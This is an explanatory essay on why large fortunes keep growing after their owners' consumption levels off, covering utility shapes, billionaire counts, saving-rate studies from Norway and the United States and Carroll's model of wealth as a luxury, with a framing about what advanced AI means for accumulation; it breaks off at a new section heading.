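# Why wealth accumulation may not stop when people have more than they can spend, and what that means for incentives in the age of AI

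## What is the puzzle of wealth that nobody can spend?

Wealth accumulation means adding to what a person, family, company or state owns, usually by earning a return on assets and spending less than that return. The simplest explanation for it is that people save now to spend later. That explanation fits very large fortunes badly, because their owners could hardly spend all the money on themselves. Economists have long asked why accumulation continues past that point. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the question more important, because many people expect AI to make goods so plentiful that the rich and powerful will have enough and stop competing for more.

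A fortune of $100 billion that earns 5% a year brings in $5 billion, or about $13.7 million a day, and an owner who spends less than that ends the year richer. If she spends $1 million every day on things she cannot resell, her fortune still doubles in about 15 years, compared with a little over 14 if she spends nothing. Even if prices rise 2% a year, she would have to spend about $8.2 million a day to stop the purchasing power of her fortune from growing.

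The journalist Ezra Klein relates that the economist Austan Goolsbee once calculated how much Larry Ellison, the co-founder of the software company Oracle, would have to spend to keep his fortune from growing. Ellison then had about $16 billion. At a 10% return, he needed to spend more than $30 million a week, or $183,000 an hour. His California mansion had cost around $100 million, or about three weeks of that return, and even this was partly saving, since he could sell the mansion again.

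If *W* is wealth, *r* the yearly return and *C* yearly spending, then wealth grows whenever *C* is less than *rW* (leaving out wages and taxes). As wealth grows, so does *rW*, and the owner must spend more each year to stop the growth. Wealth can grow even when its owner spends much of the return. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes (1930) traced the growth of £40,000 that Queen Elizabeth I invested out of Francis Drake's plunder. He estimated that Britain earned about 6.5% a year on its foreign investments, spent half of that at home and left the other half to compound. At 3.25% a year, £40,000 in 1580 corresponds roughly to the £4 billion that Britain held abroad when he wrote.

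### Wealth, income, saving and utility

Wealth is the market value of what someone owns minus what they owe. Income is what they receive over a period, such as a year's wages, rent and dividends. Consumption is what they spend on goods and services for their own use, which excludes investing and giving. Saving is income minus consumption.

The measured saving rate of rich people depends heavily on whether income includes increases in the value of assets they already hold. Suppose a shareholder receives $2 million in dividends in a year, her shares rise in value by $8 million, and she consumes $1 million. Her saving rate is 50% if the $8 million gain is excluded (the net rate) and 90% if it is included (the gross rate).

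Economists use "utility" to mean how much an outcome is worth to a person, and "marginal utility" to mean how much one more dollar is worth to them. Most economists assume that marginal utility diminishes, so each extra dollar is worth less to its owner than the last. How it diminishes and whether it ever reaches zero are important here. The table gives made-up values for four people with different preferences, scaled to be equal at 10 units of resources.

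| Resources held | Satiated | Bounded | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 18.2 | 20 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 19.8 | 30 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 19.98 | 40 | 10,000 |

The satiated person values every unit up to the tenth and none after it. With bounded preferences, more is always better, but total value approaches a ceiling, which is 20 in this example (the formula is 20*x*/(*x* + 10), where *x* is resources). Logarithmic preferences have no ceiling, and every tenfold increase in resources adds 10 and every doubling adds about 3, whatever the starting point. With linear preferences, doubling resources always doubles their value. Values can be compared only within a column, and the zero under "Logarithmic" is an arbitrary starting point.

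Going from 1,000 units to 10,000 is worth nothing to the satiated person and 0.18 to the bounded one, who would accept the increase as a gift but make little effort to get it. It is worth 10 to the person with logarithmic preferences, the same amount she gained by going from 1 unit to 10, and 9,000 to the linear one.

Each extra dollar can therefore be worth less than the last without ever becoming worthless, and much of the dispute about wealth comes from confusing diminishing value with satiation. Under logarithmic preferences, a dollar is worth a thousandth as much to someone with a thousand times the money. But investment returns are proportional to the amount invested, and a 5% gain adds as much utility for someone with $100 billion as for someone with $100,000, so another good year is worth having however rich the owner becomes.

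Diminishing gains from wealth are easily mistaken for no gains at all. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) cites findings that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, and infers that cooperation becomes easier because people can give or trade away resources that would bring them "little or no gain". On a logarithmic curve, the gain from each additional unit shrinks but never reaches zero. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AI at Google DeepMind, correctly made this distinction in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that demand in an automated economy would collapse only if the owners of capital had a hard limit on what they wanted and also declined to invest what they didn't spend.

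One person can also have different preferences about different things. Someone may have no use for more meals, place a limited total value on houses however many she owns, and value each additional life her charity can save, at a fixed cost per life, almost as much as the last. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) observe in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that most people would much rather be sure of power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives. Someone with linear preferences for power would be indifferent between these options.

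A growing fortune does not by itself show that its owner still wants more money. Once her consumption has levelled off, she gives up nothing she wants by leaving the money invested, so even a satiated owner grows richer unless she makes an effort to give it away. Her choices show whether she wants more when getting richer requires her to work, take risks, fight laws or push rivals aside.

### The argument in six steps

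The case that accumulation may not stop runs as follows.

1. **Personal consumption saturates.** One person can eat, travel and live in only so much, and beyond some level of wealth more money hardly changes daily life.
2. **Some actors value more for other reasons.** They want rank, influence, control of an industry or the means for some enormous project.
3. **Such actors save most and gain share.** They reinvest what others spend or give away, so their part of total wealth rises.
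4. **Rivals oblige the rest to accumulate too.** A company or state that is content with what it has may lose it to a competitor that keeps growing.
5. **Total demand for resources therefore has no evident ceiling.**
6. **Advanced AI raises what accumulation can achieve.** Wealth can then buy work, research and security that today require the cooperation of many people.

Records of spending, giving and political activity can help test the claims about consumption and motives, as can surveys. Klein reports that some economists guess the super-rich get "clout, power, the ability to dominate an industry" from their money. The economist Paul Krugman similarly argues in *Democracy in an Age of Powermaxxing* (2026) that the wealthiest Americans are buying political influence along with their vast estates. Neither remark establishes how common such motives are.

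The claim that these actors gain share rests partly on evidence and partly on arithmetic. The economist Philip Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), cites studies finding that the rich have tended to save more than the poor. If some owners persistently save more than others and earn at least the same return, their share of wealth must rise. Heirs can squander fortunes and foundations can spend them, so whether these conditions hold across generations is an empirical question, which Patel, Trammell and Imas debated in 2026.

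The claim about rivals comes mainly from theory. In a contest model, competitors spend resources to win a prize or a larger share of a total, and how much each one needs depends on how much the others have. The security dilemma in international relations is a similar idea. One state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Theory can show that such pressure is possible, but we need evidence to know how strong it is between actual companies and states.

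"No evident ceiling" is an inference from the earlier steps, and it is a weaker claim than saying demand is infinite. Physical limits exist, but they are far off. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) calculate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that capturing a thousandth of the Sun's output and turning a tenth of that into useful work would raise humanity's energy use more than a billionfold.

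The argument also supports its conclusion in two independent ways, so refuting one is not enough to refute the conclusion. Fear of rivals could keep everyone accumulating even if they all had bounded preferences. Without rivalry, a few owners who always want more could still end up with most of the wealth, provided that nothing broke up their fortunes.

The last step is a forecast about technology that does not yet fully exist, and it uses three terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Full automation means that machines can produce every good, or a close substitute, without human labour. Trammell adds the condition that capital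 is abundant, and notes that people might still work, even for very high wages. The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of assets rather than to workers. Trammell puts its historical range in developed countries at 20% to 40%, and expects it to approach 100% once labour no longer limits production. The workers' share in the United States is at an 80-year low, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of New York report that Krugman cites.

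### The expectation that plenty will be enough

Other writers have been more hopeful, and Keynes is the classic example. Writing in the Depression, he predicted that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high within a century, and that the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, might then be solved or nearly solved. People would then share the remaining work, perhaps in three-hour shifts. They would come to see the love of money for its own sake, rather than for the enjoyment it can buy, as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". Keynes also mocked the man who always puts off enjoyment, writing that he "does not love his cat, but his cat's kittens".

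Keynes divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which people feel only because meeting those needs lifts them above their neighbours. He granted that relative needs "may indeed be insatiable", since they rise with the general level, but his optimism rested on the absolute ones.

A later version of the hope is about sharing. Bostrom and colleagues argue that if growth is large enough, a small fraction of output could almost fully satisfy many values that have diminishing returns. They imagine an economy so large that 5% of it would give every person $40,000 a year and futuristic health care. With today's population, the world economy would have to be more than fifty times its present size. They also imagine a state so rich that giving 0.1% of its output as aid would secure an excellent quality of life for everyone on Earth. The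 generosity of the rich would then matter little, as long as they were not wholly indifferent.

Suppose two people have the preferences in the logarithmic column, and the one with 1,000 units gives 10 of them to the other, who has 1. The giver loses about 0.04 in utility and the receiver gains about 10.4, so the gift is worth making if the giver cares about the other person even half of one percent as much as about herself. A giver with linear preferences loses 10 however rich she is, so growing richer doesn't make it any easier for her to be generous.

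Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that growth could also ease tensions between states, and that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict. But they warn that the prospect of one country being the first to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could still set off an arms race.

The phrase "post-scarcity" makes the hopeful view sound broader than it needs to be. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes its usual meaning as a condition in which the goods that meet human needs are so abundant that they become freely available to all. Economists call a good scarce whenever its price is above zero, so a good can be both abundant and scarce. Falling costs don't guarantee abundance either. In the model of *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), supply has to outpace the demand that growing wealth creates, and even when everyone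 consumes a lot, access to the scarcest things can remain limited to a few people.

This also explains how people can disagree so sharply about the slogan that money will not matter after AGI. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* rejects it, arguing that AI makes capital an ever more general substitute for human work. A person might need almost no savings to live well in an automated economy but enormous wealth to have any influence in it.

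Keynes foresaw that many people "with intense, unsatisfied purposiveness" would still pursue wealth. He thought this would hardly matter, because everyone else would be free to stop applauding them. That is reassuring only if their accumulation doesn't affect everyone else's position, and the claims about rising shares and about rivals both imply that it would.

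## How concentrated is great wealth, and how much of it is saved?

The richest 10% of people own 75% of the world's wealth and the poorest half own 2%, according to the *World Inequality Report 2026*, as summarised in Briefly's *Just 0.001% hold three times the wealth of poorest half of humanity*. Fewer than 60,000 people, or 0.001% of the population, own three times as much as the poorest half. This group's share of the world's wealth grew from almost 4% in 1995 to more than 6%.

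### Counting billionaires

In the newest count, the Swiss bank UBS (2026) found 3,302 billionaires across 47 markets, with $19.7 trillion between them. That total was nearly 25% higher than a year earlier and more than double the $8.9 trillion of 2017. *Billionaire Census 2026*, by Imberg and Shaban (2026) for the wealth-data company Altrata, counted more billionaires (3,795) but less wealth ($15.1 trillion) in 2025. *Forbes* magazine listed 3,428 billionaires with $20.1 trillion in March 2026 (Bernama, *Global Billionaire Wealth Tops US$20 Trillion as Forbes List Hits Record 3,428*, 2026).

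| Count | Year | Billionaires | Total wealth | Average fortune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 2026 | 3,302 | $19.7 trillion | $6.0 billion |
| *Forbes*, via Bernama | 2026 | 3,428 | $20.1 trillion | $5.9 billion |
| UBS | 2025 | 2,919 | $15.8 trillion | $5.4 billion |
| Imberg and Shaban | 2025 | 3,795 | $15.1 trillion | $4.0 billion |

Timing explains most of the gap in dollars, since the two totals for 2025 are close. It doesn't explain why Altrata counted nearly 900 more billionaires than UBS did for that year. Part of the reason may be that UBS covers 47 markets and Altrata covers the whole world. Valuation matters too, because about a third of the average billionaire's portfolio consists of private companies, which have no daily market price, and Altrata values them with its own model. Almost half of Altrata's billionaires have between $1 billion and $2 billion, so modest disagreements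 about what a private company is worth can move hundreds of people across the $1 billion line, though those people hold little of the total wealth.

Wealth is also very unequal among billionaires. The average fortune in Altrata's data is $4 billion, but the median is closer to $2 billion. UBS's *Billionaire Ambitions Report 2026* (2026) calls the few famous billionaires "hardly representative" of the rest. The 29 people who had more than $50 billion each in 2025 together held 27.2% of all billionaire wealth. In 2017, only ten people had that much, and they held 7.2%.

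That comparison exaggerates the change, because more people cross a fixed dollar line as prices rise. Comparing the ten richest people in each year is fairer. The ten richest of the 29 must have held at least an equal share of the group's $4.1 trillion, or about 9.4% of all billionaire wealth, and they could have held as much as 21%. So the ten richest did pull away from other billionaires, though these totals aren't detailed enough to show by how much. Billionaires' share of the wealth owned by everyone with more than $30 million has stayed between 23% and 25% since the mid-2010s, so billionaires as a whole did not pull away from the rest of that group.

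UBS also identifies 440 "moonshot" billionaires, who put large sums into ambitious and risky ventures. They make up 13.3% of billionaires and hold $5.6 trillion, or 28.4% of billionaire wealth. Their wealth has grown by 19.3% a year since 2020, more than twice the rate for billionaires overall. *There are now a record 3,300 billionaires in the world* (Hong, 2026) quotes a member of UBS's project team who said such investments "could go to zero tomorrow". Anyone whose bets failed badly enough would no longer be a billionaire, which may explain much of the group's faster growth and makes that growth a poor guide to what a new investor of this kind should expect.

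### How much of it comes from AI

UBS attributes nearly 40% of moonshot wealth to AI. That is about $2.2 trillion, or 11% of all billionaire wealth, not counting any AI-related shares the other 2,862 billionaires own. According to Particle.news' *Forbes 2026 Billionaires List Sets Record With 3,428* (2026), *Forbes* linked at least 86 fortunes mainly to AI, 42 of them less than a year old.

Imberg and Shaban tried to measure the effect on share prices. They took the 150 listed companies that contribute most to billionaire wealth and compared those that had invested at least $30 million in AI with those that had not. Over 2024 and 2025, the AI investors outperformed the others by 23% in market value growth. But $30 million is a small sum for companies of this size, and successful companies may have had more money to invest. Gioino (2026), in *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide*,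 reports that Shaban cautioned against treating the 23% figure as precise.

### Paper wealth and real resources

Very little of a billionaire's wealth consists of things she uses. Imberg and Shaban estimate that the average billionaire's portfolio is 38% shares in listed companies, 34.5% stakes in private ones, 25.8% cash and other liquid assets, and 1.7% real estate and luxuries such as art, jewellery and cars. In a $2 billion fortune, that 1.7% would be $34 million.

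A shareholding is valued at the current share price times the number of shares held. Suppose a founder owns 200 million shares in her company, and the price rises from $100 to $150 because investors expect higher profits. She is $10 billion richer, but no food, labour or steel has been transferred to her. She draws on those resources only when she spends, which she can fund by selling shares, borrowing against them or taking dividends. She probably couldn't raise the full $10 billion, because selling a large stake quickly would push the price down.

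Share prices can rise even when expected profits don't. A share that pays $5 a year forever is worth $100 if investors require a 5% return and $125 if they accept 4%. If the required return falls from 5% to 4%, the owner's share is worth 25% more but still pays $5 a year.

Comparing fortunes with national economies can be misleading, because a fortune is wealth and the size of an economy is a single year's output. Gioino notes that Altrata's figure for billionaire wealth, $15.1 trillion, is close to half the size of the US economy, at $32.5 trillion. This does not mean that billionaires use up half of America's output.

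Paper wealth still matters because shares are claims on future profits and usually carry votes. Without selling a share, a founder with a controlling stake can decide what her company builds, whom it hires and how much computing power it buys. If the company's value rose because it found a way to overcharge its customers, they have lost money, but the share price alone doesn't show whether that happened.

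These valuations can change quickly. Elon Musk was worth an estimated $839 billion in March 2026, half a trillion more than a year earlier, because his companies Tesla and SpaceX had risen in value, according to City AM's *Forbes 40th Annual World’s Billionaires List* (2026). His gain was about an eighth of the total increase in billionaires' wealth. He became the first trillionaire after SpaceX went public in mid-2026, but only temporarily, according to Imberg and Shaban.

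AI shares then fell in the autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5%, which left it about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). Someone with $100 billion in shares that followed the chip index would have lost $25 billion in those two months, an amount that would take 68 years to spend at $1 million a day. That person could still have lived as before, and nobody else would have received the $25 billion.

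### Do the rich save more of their income?

In *Do the Rich Save More?* (2004), Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes ranked American households by estimated lifetime income and found that saving rates rose strongly with it. Newer studies show that whether the rich save a larger share of their income depends heavily on capital gains, which are increases in the price of assets people already own.

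The most detailed evidence comes from Norway, which taxes wealth as well as income and so collects a yearly account of each household's assets and debts, mostly from third parties. *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution* (Fagereng, Holm and colleagues, 2025) uses these tax records for 2006 to 2015, with 33.4 million yearly observations of individuals. It divides people into a hundred equal groups by wealth and finds the median saving rate in each.

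The net saving rate, which excludes capital gains, was about 7% of income for nearly everyone above the poorest quarter, and was not noticeably higher for people with large fortunes than for those with modest ones. The gross saving rate, which counts capital gains as both income and saving, rose with wealth and reached about 50% for the richest 1%.

The two rates diverge because wealthier people own more assets relative to their income and tend to keep them when prices rise. Some economists call this "saving by holding".

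The net saving rate stayed about as flat as before in 2008 and 2009, when asset prices fell for much of the population. Norwegians did not set aside more to make up for their losses, just as they did not sell assets to spend their gains. The pattern also held, with small differences, among people of similar age, earnings, education and past saving.

The results are least reliable for the very rich. They own much of their wealth through companies, and a company that reinvests its profits is in effect saving for its owners. When the economists counted all reinvested profits as the owners' saving, the average net saving rate of the top 1% was about 20%. When they counted only those of unlisted companies that people owned directly, it was about minus 10%. The economists are confident that the net rate is flat up to the 99th percentile, but not beyond it. The records also leave out assets that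 people hold directly abroad, and the economists cite an estimate that the wealthiest 0.1% own 77% of Scandinavian offshore wealth. Most of the top 1% of Norwegians are also far from being billionaires, since about $1 million was enough to be in the top 10%.

A flat saving rate is what a standard economic model predicts. In its simplest version, with constant wages and asset prices, the share of income that people save is

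(*r* − *ρ*) / (*γr*)

where *r* is the return on wealth, *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Wealth doesn't appear in the formula. Logarithmic preferences correspond to *γ* = 1, so with a 5% return and a 3% discount rate, everyone saves 40% of their income, whether they have $100,000 or $100 billion. Fagereng and colleagues show that the net rate stays flat when asset prices rise, as long as wages and the income from assets grow at the same rate. If people expect the income from assets to grow faster, the model predicts that the wealthy will save a smaller part of their current income than others do.

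So people can keep accumulating at every level of wealth without any special love of money. But the simple model also implies that they spend a lot. With the numbers above, someone with $100 billion and no wages would save $2 billion a year and spend the other $3 billion of her income, or 3% of her wealth.

Direct measures of what billionaires consume are hard to find, but their possessions give a rough idea. Replacing all her houses, art, jets and yachts every year would cost the average billionaire about 1.7% of her wealth, and in reality they last for years. This leaves out staff, travel and parties, which can be expensive, but it suggests that the owners of the largest fortunes consume much less than the model predicts. Fagereng and colleagues allow for other explanations. For example, a strong wish to leave money to heirs would raise the saving of the rich, but fast-growing income from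 assets could lower it by a similar amount, so the net saving rate would still look flat.

### Evidence from the United States

Capital gains play a similar role in American data. *Saving Rate Heterogeneity across the Wealth Distribution in the United States* (Van Langenhove, 2025) uses the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that follows the same households over time. It finds that capital gains made up more than 80% of total saving among the wealthiest tenth. The survey includes too few very rich people to reveal much about smaller groups at the top.

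Earlier American estimates compared a wealth group, such as the richest tenth, across years, even though some households had moved in or out. Van Langenhove found that this method understates saving rates and exaggerates how much they differ between rich and poor. Lists of billionaires have a similar problem, because each new list adds people who have recently become rich and drops those who have lost their fortunes. Growth in the total therefore does not measure how fast a typical billionaire's wealth grew.

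Van Langenhove also measured saving as a share of wealth, which is the rate at which a household's wealth grows. Depending on the method, this rate was stable across the distribution or rose only moderately. The rate matters because a household's share of total wealth rises only if its wealth grows faster than average. Suppose one person has $10 million and saves half of a $1 million income, while another has $100,000 and saves a tenth of a $50,000 income. The first saves a much larger share of income, but both see their wealth grow by 5%, so the first remains a hundred times as rich as the second.

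*Do the Rich Really Save More?*, a 2025 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, finds a larger role for active saving. It uses the 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, which deliberately includes many wealthy households, and compares each household's wealth with its lifetime earnings. A household that has earned $10 million and now owns $5 million has a ratio of 0.5. Only the top 10–20% of earners had consistently high ratios. Excluding unrealised capital gains, the ratio was flat across most of the distribution but still higher for the top 10%. This suggests that rising asset prices are not the only reason the rich save more. However, the ratio doesn't measure thrift alone, because an inheritance or a good investment can also raise it.

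Differences between the studies and between the countries help reconcile the Norwegian and Boston results. The Boston economists ranked households by what they had earned, while the Norwegian study ranked people by what they owned. A well-paid surgeon who saves a lot ranks high in the first, and a pensioner whose house has risen sharply in value ranks high in the second. Norway also has generous public pensions and free health care, which reduce the need to save, and housing makes up 45% of the net worth of its top 1%, compared with 23% in the United States.

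Large fortunes therefore seem to grow mainly because their owners don't sell assets that are rising in price. The owners may want ever more wealth, but a founder might also keep her shares to retain control of her company, to put off a tax that many countries charge only on sale, or because she never got round to selling. Norwegians' behaviour in 2008 and 2009 looks more like inertia than the pursuit of a target, because someone aiming for a particular sum would have saved more after a loss.

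Inertia alone can't explain why billionaires keep accumulating wealth. Nearly three-quarters of the 111 clients UBS surveyed planned to put more money into moonshot ventures over the next 15 years, and their most common reasons included long-term value creation and a lasting impact on future generations. The survey covers only one bank's clients and relies on their stated intentions, but people who had stopped caring how their money was used would be unlikely to plan such risky investments.

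## Why do very rich people go on saving?

Economists usually begin with the life-cycle model, in which people save while they work so they can keep spending in old age. They may put aside extra in case they lose their jobs, fall ill or live to 100, but they have no use for money they will never spend. In the dynastic model, people also save for their descendants, whose spending they value much as they value their own. In a wealth-in-utility model, owning wealth also gives people something that spending it wouldn't, such as pride, status or power. Economists also call this the "capitalist spirit" model, after the sociologist Max Weber's account of people who pursue wealth as an end in itself.

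In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, Carroll (2000) argued that the richest households' behaviour makes sense only if they value wealth beyond what they or their heirs will buy with it. His main evidence came from the Survey of Consumer Finances for 1983, 1989, 1992 and 1995.

### Saving for one's own old age

Carroll started with a computer simulation of life-cycle savers who face realistic risks. Three other economists had shown that such a model produces about the right average wealth for Americans. Carroll found that it does so only because two errors cancel out. The simulated median household is richer than the real one, and the simulated richest 1% are much poorer than the real richest 1%.

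Patience alone does not seem to explain why the rich save so much. Carroll cut the rate at which his simulated savers discount the future from 3% a year to zero, so that they cared as much about spending at 80 as at 40. They saved more, but the wealthiest of them still had far less wealth, relative to their incomes, than the top 1% of real households.

Life-cycle savers should also like annuities, which pay an income for life and so let buyers spend everything without running out. Carroll estimated that the average household over 65 held about 55% of its wealth in this form, counting state pensions and home equity, while the richest 1% held only 10%. Part of this gap arises because a state pension makes up far more of an ordinary household's wealth than of a great fortune. But the rich could have bought annuities with the rest of their money, and mostly they hadn't.

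Carroll called this evidence suggestive but not conclusive, since annuities may be poor value and a rich person may want cash available for an expensive treatment. The evidence also gives little support to a taste for wealth, because people who enjoy holding wealth might buy either more annuities or fewer, as Kaplow (2009) showed in *Utility from Accumulation*. Buying an annuity reduces what they own now but increases what they own later if they live long enough.

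A stronger test is whether rich people draw down their fortunes as they age. Carroll's simulated savers were drawing theirs down at a substantial pace by about age 80. In the four surveys, the average wealth of the top 1% levelled off around age 65 and did not noticeably fall after that. The surveys compare people of different ages rather than following the same people over time, and richer people tend to live longer, so the averages could hide some decline. But the hidden decline would have to be large to match Carroll's model.

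### Saving for heirs

If parents save because they care about their children's spending, they should leave more to a poorer child than to a richer one, and people without children should leave nothing. Neither prediction fits the evidence well. Carroll cites a study in which about 80% of parents with several children left them roughly equal amounts. He also calculated from a study of 1982 estate tax returns that childless people had left almost exactly as much, on average, as people with children.

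In the 1992 survey, interviewers asked people for their five most important reasons for saving. Leaving an inheritance came first for 2% of 652 households in the richest 1%, and 4% included it in their five. In the whole sample of 3,254 households, the figures were 3% and 5%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

The 1992 and 1995 surveys also asked whether people spent more than their income. Among wealthy elderly people with children, 5% said they usually did and 23% said they had in the past year. Almost none of those without children said either. But only about a tenth of elderly couples have no children, and Carroll had data on too few wealthy ones to estimate how their wealth changed with age. Childless people may also be saving for a niece, a friend or a charity.

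Carroll's most informal evidence came from a focus group that *Saving and Financial Planning* (Kennickell, Starr-McCluer and Sunden, 1996) describes in detail. Eight people met in Chicago one evening in February 1995. The recruiters had looked for people with incomes above $250,000, net worth above $600,000, or both. Participants said they saved for retirement, their children's education, ageing parents, illness and the risk of losing a job. Nobody mentioned bequests as a reason, though one woman joked about her daughter wanting her jewellery when she died.

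None of the eight was very rich, and few owed much of their wealth to a business or an inheritance, so they tell us little about billionaires. Nobody said they saved because they liked being wealthy, which is a problem for Carroll's own theory, and most of the reasons they gave fit the life-cycle model. Their silence about the pleasures of wealth should count against Carroll's theory if their silence about bequests counts against the dynastic model. People may not know why they save, or may prefer to give a respectable reason.

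Some rich families do save for their descendants. At least 11 households on the 1995 *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans included descendants of Pierre du Pont, who died in 1817. Carroll accepts that the dynastic model roughly describes some families, but not that it explains why the rich in general save.

### A model in which wealth is a luxury

In Carroll's own model, a person has a fixed amount to divide between lifetime spending, *c*, and wealth that she never spends, *w*. She gets utility from both:

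*c*^(1−*ρ*) / (1−*ρ*) from spending, and (*w*+*γ*)^(1−*α*) / (1−*α*) from wealth.

Here *ρ* measures how quickly extra spending loses its value, and *α* measures how quickly extra wealth does. *ρ* and *γ* had other meanings in the earlier saving-rate formula. When *α* is 1, the expression for wealth becomes a logarithm. The constant *γ* keeps the first dollar of wealth from being infinitely valuable, so people with little money spend all of it.

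One more unit of spending is worth *c*^(−*ρ*) to her, and one more unit of wealth is worth (*w*+*γ*)^(−*α*). If spending were worth more, she would spend more and keep less, and if wealth were worth more she would do the reverse. So she does best where the two are equal:

*c*^(−*ρ*) = (*w*+*γ*)^(−*α*), which gives *w* = *c*^(*ρ*/*α*) − *γ*.

Carroll worked through the case where *ρ* = 2, *α* = 1 and *γ* = 1. Then *w* = *c*² − 1, and people with different amounts of money divide it as follows.

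| Total | Spent | Kept | Share spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| 109 | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| 10,099 | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1,000,999 | 1,000 | 999,999 | 0.1% |

All five people have the same preferences. If the person with 10,099 units spent the same share as the person with 109, about 9%, she would spend about 927 units. The last unit she spent would be worth only about 1/859,000 to her, while the last unit she kept would be worth about 1/9,170, more than 90 times as much. She therefore spends only 100 units, the amount at which the last unit spent and the last unit kept are worth the same to her.

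Economists call something a luxury if people devote a larger share of their money to it as they get richer. Wealth is a luxury here because *α* is below *ρ*, which means the value of an extra dollar of wealth falls more slowly than the value of an extra dollar of spending. Very rich people would spend about half of what they had if *α* and *ρ* were equal, and nearly all of it if *α* were larger than *ρ*.

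Ma and Toda proved a more general result for people who make these choices year after year in *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption* (2025). In Carroll's notation, the spending of the very rich grows in proportion to wealth raised to the power *α*/*ρ*. In his example that power is a half, so a person with a hundred times the wealth spends ten times as much. When Ma and Toda fitted their model to data, it reproduced the high saving rates of wealthy households.

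Carroll wrote that "even a modest amount of greed will suffice" to keep the rich saving, as long as it fades more slowly than the appeal of spending. If wealth mattered only a hundredth as much as in the table, people would still come to spend just 9%, but at about 11,000 units instead of 109.

The model also implies, oddly, that a tax on bequests could stop moderately well-off people from leaving anything while hardly changing how the richest behave. With no tax, someone with 2 units would spend 1.3 and leave 0.7, but with an 80% tax she would spend everything. The same tax would raise the spending of the person with 10,099 units only from 100 to 100.02, and would collect most of what she left.

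Carroll recognised a weakness in this approach. As the economist Joan Robinson complained, anyone can explain any behaviour by assuming that people get utility from it. Wealth-in-utility models make this problem worse because they are so flexible. *The spirit of capitalism and savings behavior*, for instance, treats the life-cycle and bequest models as special cases of a wealth-in-utility model.

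Carroll therefore looked for independent support in what rich people have said about themselves. The oil billionaire H. L. Hunt called money "just a way of keeping score" and said that someone with $200,000 a year was, for practical purposes, as well off as he was. Other tycoons said they wanted power. Such remarks show that these motives exist, but quotations from famous people are a poor guide to how common they are. Carroll also argued that pride in one's work, status, power and plans for philanthropy would all lead a person to save in much the same way, so researchers can't distinguish these motives using saving data alone.

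### Effects on inequality and the wider economy

Economists disagree about whether a taste for wealth makes wealth more unequal. Francis (2007), in *Wealth and the Capitalist Spirit*, simulated 10,000 households from age 25 to 80, using preferences like Carroll's. The richest 1% owned 5.5% of all wealth without a taste for wealth, and between 11% and 15% with it in her main cases. The real figure among Americans aged 25 to 65 was 14%.

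The close match is less impressive than it looks because Francis had little evidence to guide her choice of *α* and *γ*, and the effect disappeared when she set *γ* at $10 million. Across Americans of all ages, the richest 1% owned about 34% of wealth in 1998. Francis concluded that a model would also need business profits to explain the largest estates.

By contrast, Luo and Young (2009), in *The Wealth Distribution and the Demand for Status*, found that adding a taste for wealth to their model made wealth more equal, and that no choice of parameters made it less equal than it was without that taste. They explained why in a 2004 version of the paper. The people in their model live forever, have identical preferences and differ only in their luck at work, so each of them will eventually be both rich and poor. Because they dislike swings in wealth as well as in spending, they save to avoid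 being poor, which brings their levels of wealth closer together.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about how long people's advantages last. The households in Francis's simulation start with very different earning power and die at 80, and only those with high earnings become rich enough for the taste for wealth to affect them. That seems more realistic than a world in which everyone is rich at some point. But neither simulation explains billionaires, because neither includes founders whose companies grow a thousandfold.

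In *Wealth Preferences and Wealth Inequality*, Hanaki and Shimodaira (2024) tested the idea in a laboratory by rewarding participants for accumulating wealth. Inequality widened when participants started out very unequal but not when the initial differences were small. Richer participants tended to spend more than was best for them, which partly offset the effect.

Macroeconomists now use a taste for wealth to explain several other puzzles. One is that American interest rates on safe assets have been lower than standard models predict. Luo, Nie and Zou (2021), in *Wealth in the Utility Function and Consumption Inequality*, found that a slight taste for wealth is enough to explain this in their model, whereas without it people would have to dislike risk to an implausible degree. Straub (2019) found in American survey data that consumption rises less than in proportion to lasting income, and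 his estimate implies that a household with ten times the lasting income of another consumes about five times as much.

Akesaka, Mikami and Ono (2024), in *Insatiable Wealth Preference*, estimate from a national survey of Japanese households that the value of an extra yen of financial assets never falls below a certain positive level, whereas in Carroll's model it keeps shrinking towards zero. If they are right, people who already consume a lot will prefer to add to their savings, and the economy can stagnate for lack of spending. They suggest this happened in Japan, where household consumption has slowed sharply since the early 1990s while financial assets have kept growing. But a household survey can't show directly what happens at levels of wealth that almost nobody in it has reached.

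### Other reasons to hold on to a fortune

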